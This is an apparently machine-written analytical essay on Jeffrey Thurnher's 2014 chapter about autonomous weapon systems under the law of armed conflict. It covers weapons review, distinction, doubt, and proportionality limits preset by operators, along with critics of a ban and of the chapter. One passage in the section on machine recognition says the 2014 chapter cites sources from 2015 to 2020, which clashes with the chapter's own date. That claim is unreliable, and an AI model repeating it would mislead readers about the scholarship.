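# Jeffrey Thurnher's 2014 chapter on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

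## The chapter, its author and the debate it entered

"Examining Autonomous Weapon Systems from a Law of Armed Conflict Perspective" is a 2014 book chapter by Jeffrey S. Thurnher, a lawyer in the US Army. It is about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Thurnher asks whether armed forces could use such weapons and still obey the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), the rules on how states may fight wars. He answers that these weapons are not unlawful in themselves. He thinks using them will be lawful in some settings, such as under water or in a desert, and unlawful in others, such as in a city where the machine cannot tell soldiers from residents.

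The chapter appeared in *New Technologies and the Law of Armed Conflict*, a collection edited by Hitoshi Nasu and Robert McLaughlin. Thurnher begins with the technology, then asks whether the weapon itself is lawful and whether a given use of it would be. He then turns to two matters on which he suspects the law may need fresh thinking. One is subjective judgement, his term for evaluations that the law requires but calculation cannot settle, such as how much civilian harm is excessive. The other is who bears responsibility for what the weapon does.

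Thurnher was then a lieutenant colonel in the Army's legal branch and taught international law at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. He wrote in his own name, and a note to the chapter states that his views should not be taken as those of the Defense Department or any other part of the government. He came to the subject from military service rather than a university. According to *COL Jeffrey S. Thurnher*, a profile on West Point's law-of-war site Articles of War, he spent four years as an intelligence officer in Germany and Kosovo, and his legal posts have included brigade lawyer in Afghanistan, NATO legal adviser and, later, chief lawyer of the 82d Airborne Division. Lawyers in such posts tell commanders what they may do, and the chapter takes its questions in roughly the order a commander would need them answered.

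### The dispute over a ban

Thurnher's first article on the subject, *No One at the Controls*, appeared in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* in October 2012, shortly before the public debate began. He wrote it for operational commanders, the officers who plan and run campaigns. He told them that autonomous targeting would probably be lawful in most circumstances, and advised them to keep the machines to places with few civilians, use them mainly against a declared enemy force, and include a means of calling them off. He also argued that the United States "should fully commit itself to harnessing the potential of fully autonomous targeting", because rivals might otherwise overtake it.

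On 19 November 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. It called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built one. In the accompanying release, Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that the weapons would lack the human qualities that act as legal and non-legal checks on killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm they did would weaken the law's power to deter.

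Weapons are rarely banned before anyone has fielded them. Thurnher and his later co-author Michael Schmitt found only one modern precedent, the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently. They thought armies had lost very little by it, since lasers that dazzle temporarily can generally do the same job.

Thurnher replied mildly within two months with *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), one of the short papers that the American Society of International Law calls Insights. The law professor Kenneth Anderson (2013), in *Readings*, described the series as non-technical background for journalists and the general public. Thurnher set out the rules that an autonomous weapon would have to meet and where meeting them might be difficult, but did not say whether states should ban such weapons.

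The Harvard article, by contrast, is written for lawyers and runs to some fifty pages in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. Thurnher wrote it with Schmitt, who chaired his department at the Naval War College. They wanted to defeat the proposed ban. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) called an outright ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". They argued that nobody yet knew what the weapons would look like, and that a ban might deprive commanders of a tool that could spare civilians.

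By the time the Harvard article appeared, in May 2013, the other side had grown. A coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had formed in April, with Human Rights Watch as its coordinator, as Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records. Christof Heyns, a law professor who served as the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings, had devoted his annual report to the UN Human Rights Council to what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He presented it at the end of May, and on 30 May states discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum for the first time, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. (Article 36 is a British campaign group.)

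Heyns asked for a moratorium, under which states would stop work on the weapons while they negotiated an agreement that might or might not prohibit them. JURIST mistakenly described this as a call for a ban in its headline, *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). Human Rights Watch (2013) urged the United States and every other country to carry out Heyns's request.

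His reasons also went beyond the law of armed conflict. He told the council that "machines lack morality and mortality" and therefore should not hold powers of life and death over people. This objection would apply even to a machine that followed every rule on targeting.

Thurnher finished the chapter after these events, since he last consulted one of its sources on 28 June 2013. He cites both *Losing Humanity* and Heyns, and predicts that states will not agree to a ban at this stage, because the weapons could protect a country's own troops and strike more precisely. In the chapter he no longer calls for an American commitment to autonomous targeting. He complains that people have often confused the law with policy, morality and ethics, and says he will deal only with the law.

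Thurnher is still enthusiastic about the technology, writing that the weapons offer "tremendous promise" and will prove "invaluable", but he no longer recommends that any government build them. This narrower aim makes the chapter easier to defend than the 2012 article. It also means that the chapter cannot answer Heyns's claim that no machine should decide to kill a human being, even if Thurnher is right on every point of law. His arguments are a stronger challenge to *Losing Humanity*, because much of its case is that the machines could not comply with the law.

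### The law in outline

Most of the rules that Thurnher applies are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never joined the treaty, but many of its rules still bind the United States because they are also part of customary law. Customary rules bind all states, including those outside the treaty, because states generally follow them as law.

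Which rules count as custom is not fully settled. The International Committee of the Red Cross published a long study of the question in 2005, but the US government told the committee in a 2006 letter that it did not accept the study's findings on certain provisions. In an endnote to the 2013 Insight, Thurnher explains that he looks at what the United States does. It has treated many of the Protocol's provisions as legal obligations, and unless he says otherwise, the ones he discusses are those it "appears to recognize" as custom.

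His example is the ban on attacks with weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective. The United States has accepted a similar rule in another treaty, the 1980 convention on certain conventional weapons, so he infers that it regards the Protocol's version as customary too. The inference is reasonable, though it is not the same as a statement from the government.

In the chapter he repeatedly calls rules customary without giving this explanation. The match is also incomplete. In a 2018 chapter on precautions in attack, Thurnher noted that the United States had disputed that one of the Protocol's provisions in that area was customary.

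The argument depends mostly on the distinction between weapons law and targeting law. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, however it is used, while targeting law determines whether a particular use of a lawful weapon is allowed. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of a rifle, which is a lawful weapon even though a soldier who shoots a prisoner of war with it breaks the law. Biological weapons, by contrast, are unlawful in themselves, so a state may not use them even against enemy troops in the field. A new weapon must satisfy both bodies of law before an army may take it into battle.

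The distinction between an unlawful weapon and an unlawful use of a weapon matters a great deal for a proposed ban. To show that autonomous weapons are unlawful in themselves, a critic has to find a defect they have wherever they are used. Even very strong evidence that such a weapon would kill the wrong people in a crowded town shows only that a commander must not use it there. Schmitt and Thurnher accuse Human Rights Watch of confusing the two. The accusation has some force as a reading of existing law. But states can make a treaty to ban a weapon that existing law allows, so the distinction cannot by itself prove that a ban would be wrong.

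Thurnher adopted this scheme after his 2012 article, which assessed the weapons under four general principles in turn (military necessity, distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering) and did not separate the weapon from its use. The separation first appears in the 2013 Insight, where he credits it to Schmitt's forthcoming reply to the critics.

The chapter's core legal analysis then follows the Insight closely, often sentence by sentence. It presents the rules in the same order and uses the same examples: a warhead filled with glass as a weapon that causes needless injury, and the Demilitarised Zone in Korea as a battlefield without civilians.

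Thurnher worked so directly from the earlier paper that his chapter even repeats one of its mistakes. Both texts correctly say that Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review new weapons for legality before using them. But both also have a nearly identical note that places part of this duty in Article 48, which covers distinction, the duty to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. The wrong number probably came from the source that both notes cite, the *Tallinn Manual* on cyber warfare, whose rule on weapons reviews is Rule 48. The mistake doesn't affect the argument.

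The pages on subjective judgement and responsibility come instead from the Harvard article, condensing about four pages on judgement and another four on accountability. In the Insight, Thurnher had written that judging whether an attacker had taken every feasible precaution might prove one of the biggest challenges for an autonomous system, but he had not offered a solution. The Harvard article's answer is that people will still make these judgements, only earlier, when they program the weapon and when they decide to launch it. A reader who knows the Insight and the Harvard article will find little new in the chapter's legal reasoning. The chapter is more valuable for presenting the whole argument in one place, without the polemic.

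### The weapons Thurnher had in mind

Thurnher takes his definition of an autonomous weapon system from the Pentagon's 2012 directive on the subject. Like the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch, he states that no country yet had a fully autonomous weapon in its arsenal.

The word "fully" is important there. Schmitt and Thurnher quote more of the Pentagon's definition than the chapter does, and the longer version expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override, if they can select and attack targets without further input. Several armed forces had owned such weapons for years. The American Patriot and Aegis systems defend against incoming missiles in this way, and Israel's Iron Dome against rockets. The Phalanx gun on American warships goes further and fires automatically at anything that matches the speed, altitude and other features of an incoming missile. Naval mines that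 respond to the sound or magnetism of a passing ship are older still.

The two authors say the only substantive difference between a supervised system and a fully autonomous one is that a person watches the supervised one and can override it. So the premise is true of weapons that nobody watches and that are free to search for people or vehicles to attack, but not of every weapon that picks its own target. The step from one kind to the other may be rather small.

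Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish both kinds from semi-autonomous weapons, which attack targets that a human has chosen. For example, a pilot locks a "fire and forget" missile onto a tank, and the missile then guides itself to the target.

In the chapter, Thurnher gives three military reasons why states will want weapons with more autonomy. First, an enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted aircraft needs to complete its mission, whereas an autonomous aircraft can carry on without one. Second, remote control takes many people; the Harvard article cites an estimate of at least fifty-five to operate a single Predator drone. Third, Thurnher expects combat to become too fast for human operators, so a force that keeps them in control would lose to one that does not.

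These reasons concern military advantage and do not establish legality. The jamming argument even raises a legal problem, because an operator who has lost the link can no longer correct the weapon's instructions when the situation on the ground changes. Thurnher concedes this in a footnote about systems that work under water or amid heavy jamming.

He points to machines that could already move by themselves as evidence that the technology was coming. K-MAX helicopters had flown cargo along programmed routes to bases in Afghanistan. The US Navy's X-47B could take off from an aircraft carrier and land on it, and Britain was developing the Taranis, a supersonic attack aircraft. None of them chose targets. The most warlike example in the chapter is an American design for an unmanned vessel that would hunt submarines for up to three months. The Harvard article adds, as the chapter does not, that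 the vessel would need a human's approval before it attacked, at least at first.

His forecasts go further than this evidence. He repeats a projection that autonomous weapons will be the main weapons on the battlefield within twenty years. He expects them to run on "strong" artificial intelligence, able to respond independently to complex problems, though he acknowledges in a note that experts disagree on when or whether it will arrive. In his 2018 chapter, Thurnher still described autonomous weapons as part of the future of warfare, and he cited 2012 and 2013 statements by the United States and Britain that they were not developing any that worked without human supervision.

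Thurnher's legal argument does not depend on the forecasts coming true. When he discusses subjective judgement, he assumes nearly the opposite, that for the foreseeable future no machine will be able to make the evaluations the law requires, even on the most optimistic view of progress. His argument requires only sensors and software good enough to recognise a lawful target in the particular place where a commander means to use the weapon.

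## Is the weapon lawful, and can it tell soldiers from civilians?

A lawyer advising on a new weapon first considers whether the weapon itself is lawful, before anyone chooses a target. Thurnher names two rules that could make an autonomous weapon unlawful in all circumstances, and he argues that autonomy breaches neither.

### The two bans

Article 51(4)(b) of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with any weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". Such a weapon would be as likely to strike civilians as soldiers. Thurnher thinks it doesn't matter under this rule whether a person or a machine makes the final choice of target. The weapon complies if it can receive data reliable and accurate enough to direct it at a particular military target.

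This test is easy to pass. In Schmitt and Thurnher's view, a weapon fails only if an army could never use it without putting civilians at excessive risk. Their example is the Scud missile, which Iraq fired towards cities during the Gulf War of 1990–91. Those attacks were unlawful because the missiles were too inaccurate to hit the military objectives in the cities reliably. But the Scud was not an unlawful weapon, because Iraq could also fire it at troops in open desert, and some Scuds did hit very large military bases without seriously endangering civilians. The standard rises as weapons become more accurate, and they think that many of the bombs that aircraft dropped from high altitude in the Second World War would count as indiscriminate today.

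The Harvard article also specifies that the relevant circumstances for the test are those of the weapon's intended use, a qualification Thurnher leaves out of the chapter. A weapon designed to attack people in cities is therefore unlawful in itself if it cannot tell fighters from residents. Presumably it stays unlawful even though an army could send it to a desert instead. In the chapter, Thurnher writes only that there is "little evidence" that autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves. That is fair as a comment on autonomy in general, but a government lawyer assessing a particular urban weapon would need the qualification.

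The other ban, in Article 35(2), protects enemy soldiers. It prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, meaning injuries that serve no military purpose. A warhead filled with glass breaks this rule because it makes wounds harder to treat for no military gain. This part of Thurnher's argument is hard to fault, because the rule concerns the injury a weapon causes, regardless of how the weapon finds its target. A state would break the law by putting glass warheads on any aircraft, whether autonomous or piloted.

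Human Rights Watch had suggested the Martens Clause as a further ground for calling the weapons unlawful, but Thurnher's chapter does not mention it. The clause dates from 1899 and keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Schmitt and Thurnher reply elsewhere that the clause only fills gaps, and that treaties and custom now regulate weapons so thoroughly that a weapon which satisfied all of them would be very unlikely to fail on the clause alone. They are probably right about how lawyers have usually read it. Still, by omitting the clause, the chapter leaves out the most obvious way to bring Heyns's objection, that machines should not hold power over life and death, into existing law.

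### A review that leaves out the battlefield

Article 36 requires states to review a new weapon and determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Thurnher regards weapons review as a customary duty that binds the United States too, and he adds that a substantial change to a weapon calls for a new review. American policy is to review an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the reviewing lawyers to need help from computer scientists and engineers to judge how reliable such a weapon is and how well its makers have tested it.

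They also limit what the reviewer considers. The review covers the weapon's intended use and generally leaves out proportionality and precautions in attack, since these depend on the situation. They cite the record of the conference that negotiated the Protocol, according to which a state need not foresee every possible misuse. Under the US Air Force's similar guidance, reviewers ask whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts the weapon. If none expressly prohibits it, they ask whether the weapon is calculated to cause superfluous injury and whether an attacker can direct it at a specific military objective.

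A reviewer can ask in general terms whether an attacker can direct a rifle at a military objective, because the soldier decides whom to shoot and the rifle behaves in much the same way wherever he stands. But an autonomous weapon's choice of target depends on its surroundings. The same software might identify tanks almost perfectly in an empty desert and confuse them with excavators near a building site. So the question may have no single answer for an autonomous weapon, and a reviewer who asks it in general terms could approve the weapon because it performs well in the desert.

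The requirement to review a weapon for its intended use solves most of this problem. If a state means to use the weapon in cities, the reviewer has to assess its use there. The words "in some or all circumstances" also oblige the state to work out where the weapon would be unlawful, as well as whether it always would be. A useful review would test the weapon in the settings where the state plans to use it and record the limits of the approval. Thurnher says that the reviewer also checks whether any other rule of the law of armed conflict might prohibit the weapon's use, but he does not explain how far the reviewer must consider particular settings when doing so.

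Thurnher expects future systems to "adapt and learn from their experiences and their environment". A weapon that has learned something since its review may no longer behave as it did in the tests. Thurnher does not ask whether learning counts as a substantial change. If it does, the weapon might need repeated reviews. Otherwise, its approval may rest on tests that no longer reflect its behavior.

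### How well the weapon must discriminate

After the review, targeting law applies, beginning with distinction. Thurnher says a commander may use an autonomous weapon only if it can "reasonably distinguish" soldiers from civilians, and military from civilian objects, in the battlefield circumstances at the time. The ability required therefore depends on the setting. A low level may be enough against a declared enemy force under water, in a desert or in Korea's Demilitarised Zone. The weapon may need powerful sensors and advanced recognition software on a cluttered battlefield or in a city. He accepts that even this technology would fail in some complex situations, and that a commander could not then lawfully use the weapon.

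In their Harvard article, Schmitt and Thurnher go further, arguing that armed forces may use even a weapon "completely incapable of distinguishing a civilian from a combatant" where there are no civilians, such as against a tank formation in a remote part of the desert or warships far from shipping routes. They concede that few places are always free of civilians, so armed forces would have to limit where, and arguably when, they use such a weapon. The chapter's more cautious wording is the better rule for a commander, since a herder or a fishing boat may appear unexpectedly.

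Even a desert battlefield with no civilians may contain soldiers who are trying to surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, and the law prohibits attacks on them as well. Thurnher does not discuss them in the chapter. Human Rights Watch had given the example of a system that keeps attacking someone who has stopped fighting. Schmitt and Thurnher answered that the law already forbids this, which is true, but a commander still could not know from that answer whether the system can comply.

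Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". The machine therefore has to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but does not have to work out what a soldier privately intends. The law also protects wounded soldiers whom an attacker should recognise as unable to defend themselves, given the information reasonably available. It does not expect a pilot strafing a trench from a fast aircraft to see what an infantryman in the trench can see.

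Wood concludes that weak sensors restrict where a commander may send the weapon but do not make it unlawful. He accepts in a note, however, that every autonomous weapon will arguably need at least a minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, unless its users deploy it so that the problem cannot arise, for instance in a single strike. This condition is stricter than any Thurnher sets for remote battlefields, and it would matter in the Demilitarised Zone, where the weapon's targets would include people on foot.

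In his 2012 article, Thurnher was more specific about how a machine would identify the enemy. It would look for uniforms and other distinctive signs, and he expected image recognition to do this consistently. He admitted that a robot, like a human, would struggle to tell when a person in civilian clothes was taking part in the fighting. But a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so a commander could order it to hold fire until someone shot at it, which would reveal who the fighters were. In the chapter, he leaves out both the recognition of uniforms and the hold-fire order, and writes only of sensors and software. The hold-fire order was his best answer to the problem of fighters without uniforms, though it would suit a ground robot that can survive a few bullets much better than a missile, which has only one chance to attack.

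### The missing rule on doubt

The order to hold fire appears again in the Harvard article, in a separate discussion of doubt. Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Schmitt and Thurnher add that doubt rules out an attack only when it is strong enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances.

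They then sketch how a machine might apply the rule. The software would attach values to what its sensors detect. It would rate a child-sized target as much less likely to be a fighter, and someone launching a missile as more likely. If the remaining doubt exceeded a set level, the weapon would not attack. People would choose that level in advance or adjust it for the mission, and they could allow more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet area. The two authors call the task "highly challenging" and offer the scheme only as a possibility.

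None of this is in the 2014 chapter. Thurnher evidently came to think doubt was important, because his 2016 chapter on autonomous weapons and targeting treats it as one of the two aspects of targeting that autonomy affects most.

Omitting Article 50(1) weakens the 2014 chapter in two ways. First, the phrase "reasonably distinguish" leaves it unclear to a commander what the weapon must do about people it cannot classify, and a city may contain many of them. Under Article 50(1), the weapon must not attack them. Second, Thurnher could have used this rule to answer critics who assume that a weapon will fire when it cannot classify someone.

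Thurnher never discusses who sets the permitted level of doubt or how. Recognition software typically produces a probability, so someone has to decide how high it must be before the weapon may kill a person. Even a cautious setting will not help if the probability is wrong, for example if the software mistakes a broom for a rifle and assigns that identification a very high probability.

### Fighters without uniforms

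Human Rights Watch based much of its case on wars in which fighters wear no uniform and an attacker can identify them only by what they do. Schmitt and Thurnher called these concerns exaggerated and listed what modern sensors can detect, including an object's shape, speed, material and radio emissions. Most of these capabilities are useful for finding vehicles and equipment but much less useful for deciding whether a man on a street corner is a lookout.

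Markus Wagner (2012), in *Autonomy in the Battlespace*, makes the objection more carefully. He accepts that weapons can already match a target's shape and dimensions against stored data, and he expects this to become accurate enough for certain types of target in the near future. He considers people different, because an attacker has to interpret behaviour to tell a civilian from someone taking part in the fighting.

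Wagner's main example is a search for insurgents in a village where people carry a kirpan, a dagger with religious meaning. As soldiers enter a family's compound, two boys wearing kirpans run towards them after a ball. Their father runs too, shouting at the boys in a language the soldiers do not understand. Wagner expects a human to see children at play and a frightened parent, while a machine might detect three armed people closing in. He also mentions people who carry rifles for hunting or protection, and children whom fighters force to transport weapons. A system that treats anyone with a weapon as a fighter would misidentify all these people.

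Wagner concludes that armies could lawfully use autonomous weapons so rarely that the weapons would be useless. He bases this on proportionality as well as distinction, but as a judgement on distinction it goes too far, because the weapons could still meet that rule at sea and in deserts. Thurnher agrees with him about the hardest cases, and the village would fall within the complex situations where he thinks some systems could not lawfully operate. Part of the disagreement is about words, since Wagner classes sentry guns and munitions that sense their own targets as "automated", so he does not count them among the weapons he calls useless.

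Wood argues that if nobody can tell fighters from civilians by looking at them, human soldiers must also hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act. A machine can follow the same rule by checking whether a person is armed and is aiming the weapon at someone. It would miss people who direct mortar fire by telephone or lay roadside bombs, and Wood would have a cautious system treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. This is close to Thurnher's 2012 proposal, and it largely answers the kirpan example, because the boys attack nobody. But a weapon that ignores lookouts and bomb-layers will be of limited use against an insurgency, so Wagner's objection about usefulness is stronger here than his legal one.

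Wood makes a bolder claim, using the example of an enemy command centre in a city, staffed mostly by soldiers but with five to ten civilians inside. The attacking commander can drop a guided bomb that will kill everyone, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably shoot between three and five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood argues that the drone does not breach the rule of distinction, because the commander directs the attack at a lawful target, the command centre, and the drone merely carries out a process, like a shell following its trajectory. On this view, the civilians it kills are incidental casualties, as they would have been if the commander had used the bomb.

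The argument depends on treating everything the drone does as a single attack on a building, but the drone selects people one at a time instead of destroying the building. A cleaner killed by the drone dies because the software classed him as a soldier, whereas the bomb would have killed him because he was near soldiers. Wood relies on the presumption of civilian status when he discusses guerrilla wars but does not apply it here. An attacker who knows that the drone confuses mops with rifles has reason to doubt every rifle it reports. Thurnher's condition that the weapon must reasonably distinguish soldiers from civilians is loose, but it would still be harder for this drone to meet than Wood's condition.

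### What machines can recognise

All of these positions depend on how well machines identify targets in combat, but the lawyers offer little evidence of that. Schmitt and Thurnher mostly show that people make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two American army helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. These cases show that having a human in charge doesn't always prevent mistakes. They are weaker evidence about machines, because the *Vincennes* computers got the aircraft's altitude right, and measuring altitude is much easier than recognising a civilian.

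Wood's argument is stronger for weapons that target equipment. Most autonomous weapons in use or development attack objects such as missiles, ships and tanks, which have recognisable signatures. He acknowledges that a missile that homes in on radar may still strike a civilian station, and that some anti-tank weapons may mistake farm or construction machinery for armour. He adds that Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for supply and assault, which makes recognition harder for people and machines.

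Thurnher's evidence on recognising people is thinner. He states that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, citing a think-tank report from 2016 and a law journal article from 2020. He also writes that machines can reliably recognise gestures of surrender, but in the supporting note he reports only that certain South Korean systems "are claimed" to do so, citing two articles from 2015. He gives no error rate for either task. To apply his test anywhere except the remote places where recognition matters least, a commander would need error rates measured in conditions like those of the planned attack.

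## Weighing civilian harm and choosing the means of attack

A weapon that reliably recognises enemy tanks may still find one parked beside an occupied house. Attacking the tank can be lawful even if civilians will die. The rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or property damage that would be "excessive" compared with the military advantage anticipated.

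The rule concerns the civilian harm an attacker could expect, even if the actual harm is much worse. Schmitt and Thurnher describe an attacker who reasonably expects five civilian deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen. That attacker has obeyed the rule as long as five deaths would not have been excessive. No treaty defines "excessive", and comparing the number of dead civilians with the number of dead soldiers does not settle the matter. They say only that the law permits more civilian harm as the expected military gain grows.

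Thurnher divides the test into two tasks. The weapon must estimate the civilian harm, which he thinks a machine can do, and then compare it with the military advantage, which he thinks will be harder.

### Estimating the harm

American forces estimate civilian harm using the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets it out as Defense Department policy. Planners estimate the number of casualties from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, what nearby buildings are made of and how likely civilians are to be inside. Thurnher argues that because the procedure relies on "objective and scientific criteria", autonomous weapons should "undoubtedly" be able to carry it out.

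"Undoubtedly" is too strong. A computer can calculate a blast radius, but somebody first has to find out how many people are in the house. For a planned strike, analysts may have watched the building beforehand. A weapon that searches for targets over a wide area may reach a house that nobody has studied, and its estimate of civilian harm will be no more accurate than its guess about who is indoors.

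The estimates can also be consistently too high or too low. Defense Daily, an American trade publication, quotes a suggestion that the United States could recalibrate the process if it systematically underestimates civilian casualties. The Defense Department responds that the process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the methodology with analysis of strikes. An autonomous weapon would need similar correction, because a mistake in its software would recur in every attack.

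Schmitt and Thurnher caution, as the chapter does not, that the methodology is a policy tool for determining which level of command must approve an attack, not a test of whether the attack is proportionate. A higher estimate requires approval from a more senior officer, who still has to weigh the harm against the military advantage. Similarly, the French forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) presents damage estimation as an aid to decisions "rather than a restrictive framework". In present practice, then, the estimate goes to a person who can question it, whereas an autonomous weapon would act on it directly.

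### A limit fixed in advance

Military advantage is hard for a machine to judge because it depends on the state of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher compare two attacks on the same command centre, each expected to kill five civilians. An attack early in the war gains much more than one made when the enemy is already in disarray. Likewise, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops is worth more than destroying one far from the front.

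Thurnher proposes that a person make the comparison beforehand. The operator decides how much civilian harm would be excessive for a particular target and programs that limit into the weapon. If the weapon's estimate of civilian harm exceeds the limit, it does not attack and either requests guidance or continues its mission elsewhere. Thurnher says the limits would have to be extremely conservative because the operator sets them in advance and at a distance. Commanders could also restrict where and for how long the weapon operates.

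The chapter gives no figures, but in the Harvard article Schmitt and Thurnher write that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian "would generally be reasonable" in intense fighting.

In an invented example, a commander sends an autonomous aircraft to hunt tanks during heavy fighting, with a limit of 1 expected civilian death per tank. The aircraft finds a tank near a farmhouse, and its software calculates a 40 per cent chance that the attack will kill one person inside. The expected number of deaths is 0.4, so the aircraft attacks. The next tank is beside a house where two people are almost certainly sheltering, so the software estimates 2 deaths and the aircraft does not attack.

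A single number leaves out relevant information, even in this simple case. A 4 per cent chance of killing ten people also gives an estimate of 0.4, though many commanders would see that as a different risk. The limit doesn't cover damage to homes and wells, which the legal rule includes. It also counts everyone equally, whereas Provost and Wijenayake argue in *Collateral kids* that an attacker must give harm to a child more weight than harm to an adult.

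Suppose the enemy army collapses while the aircraft is in the air. The remaining tanks are retreating, and destroying one gains little. One civilian death may now be excessive, but the limit is still 1. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that a commander would not use a weapon with a fixed limit once a tank no longer justified any civilian deaths. That works before launch, but afterwards someone has to be able to reach the aircraft to recall it or lower its limit.

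Thurnher suggested in the 2013 Insight that operators might regularly send the weapon new values for its targets. The Harvard article describes hypothetical software that adjusts the limit itself, for instance by accepting more civilian harm when it finds a concentration of tanks. The chapter mentions this possibility only in a footnote. Software that raises its own limit comes close to judging military advantage, which Thurnher doubts machines can do. It would be safer if the software could only lower the limit.

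The limit can also fail when nothing on the battlefield changes. Suppose the aircraft finds ten tanks in succession and estimates 0.9 civilian deaths for each attack. Each attack falls within the limit, but together they can be expected to kill nine civilians.

Whether the law judges each strike or the whole operation depends on what counts as an "attack". A post in EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* on proportionality explains that the rule weighs the harm expected from a specific attack, but there is no common understanding of what "attack" means. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, rather than of isolated parts. A commander who counts the advantage across the whole attack ought to count the harm across the whole attack too.

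Adding up the harm would not necessarily make the ten attacks unlawful. If destroying one tank justifies one civilian death, destroying ten justifies ten, so nine expected deaths are within the limit. The total becomes excessive if the later tanks are worth less than the earlier ones, perhaps because the enemy's advance stopped after the fourth. The clearer problem is that nobody has decided to accept nine deaths. Under the American methodology, a single strike expected to kill nine civilians would probably go to a more senior officer than a strike expected to kill fewer than one. If the ten strikes are assessed separately, at 0.9 expected deaths each, that officer might never review them.

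A second limit, on total harm across the mission, would help. If that limit were 3, the aircraft would have to stop after three tanks, because a fourth would bring the total to 3.6. In his 2012 article, Thurnher proposed a limit on the harm permissible "during a specific mission", which a commander could apply as a running total. In the chapter he ties the limit to a particular target, so it no longer caps the total for the mission.

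### The objection that judgement is more than arithmetic

Thurnher was less sure in 2012 about how a machine could satisfy proportionality. Courts and lawyers had traditionally compared an attacker's decision with what a reasonable commander would have done, and he thought it unclear whether a robot's own judgment of whether harm was excessive could meet that standard. He suggested several workarounds, including preset limits and using the weapons where the law would tolerate more civilian harm, such as against very valuable targets. By 2014 preset limits had become his main answer, which is an improvement because the machine no longer has to decide what is excessive.

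Human Rights Watch had objected in *Losing Humanity* that proportionality "requires more than a balancing of quantitative data" and that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes of human judgement. Thurnher had already answered a similar objection in 2012, from critics who said that a robot could not weigh the matter "holistically". He replied that the law requires harm to be balanced against advantage, but does not require this to be done holistically. He added that a commander's orders about acceptable harm might supply the holistic judgement anyway.

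In the Harvard article, Schmitt and Thurnher also reply that human soldiers, too, face confusing situations and have to decide quickly, and that the law requires them to be reasonable, not perfect. Schmitt and Thurnher think it wrong to ask more of a machine. They also give their general answer on subjective judgement, which is that people still decide, only earlier.

The reply about human confusion is the weaker one. A confused pilot may still notice something nobody anticipated, such as a wedding party, and break off the attack, whereas a program can respond only to what its designers enabled it to recognise. The reply that humans make the decision is better, provided a judgement made beforehand can satisfy the law.

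Schmitt and Thurnher also cite a passage in the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, which says that proportionality allows a "fairly broad margin of judgment", and infer that a limit need not be exact. But the same passage says that the question must above all be one of "common sense and good faith" for commanders, and Human Rights Watch could fairly reply that applying a numerical limit requires neither.

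Some later critics are not persuaded by Thurnher's argument. Human Rights Watch (2016) called it unwise to proceed on the assumption that the weapons might one day comply with distinction and proportionality. Brenneke (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Their Compatibility with International Humanitarian Law*, agrees with Thurnher that software can already calculate expected harm, but considers military advantage too complex and subjective for a machine to assess. Brenneke concludes that the weapons will be incompatible with the law for the foreseeable future unless humans keep control. The two lawyers agree about what machines cannot do, but disagree about whether it is enough for a human to set limits before releasing the weapon.

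### Experts do not agree on the number

Anyone who presets a limit on civilian harm needs a number they can defend. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts could agree on one. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. The researchers gave them two wartime scenarios and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate in each.

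The academics and officers understood the principle and, unlike the public, responded well to the facts that should affect the answer. But neither group came reasonably close to agreeing on the answer. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the team had hoped experts would help them find how many civilian deaths a given military gain could justify, "but they couldn't". *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) reports that 331 lawyers and legal academics were similarly sensitive to the facts when they judged whether targeted killings were proportionate.

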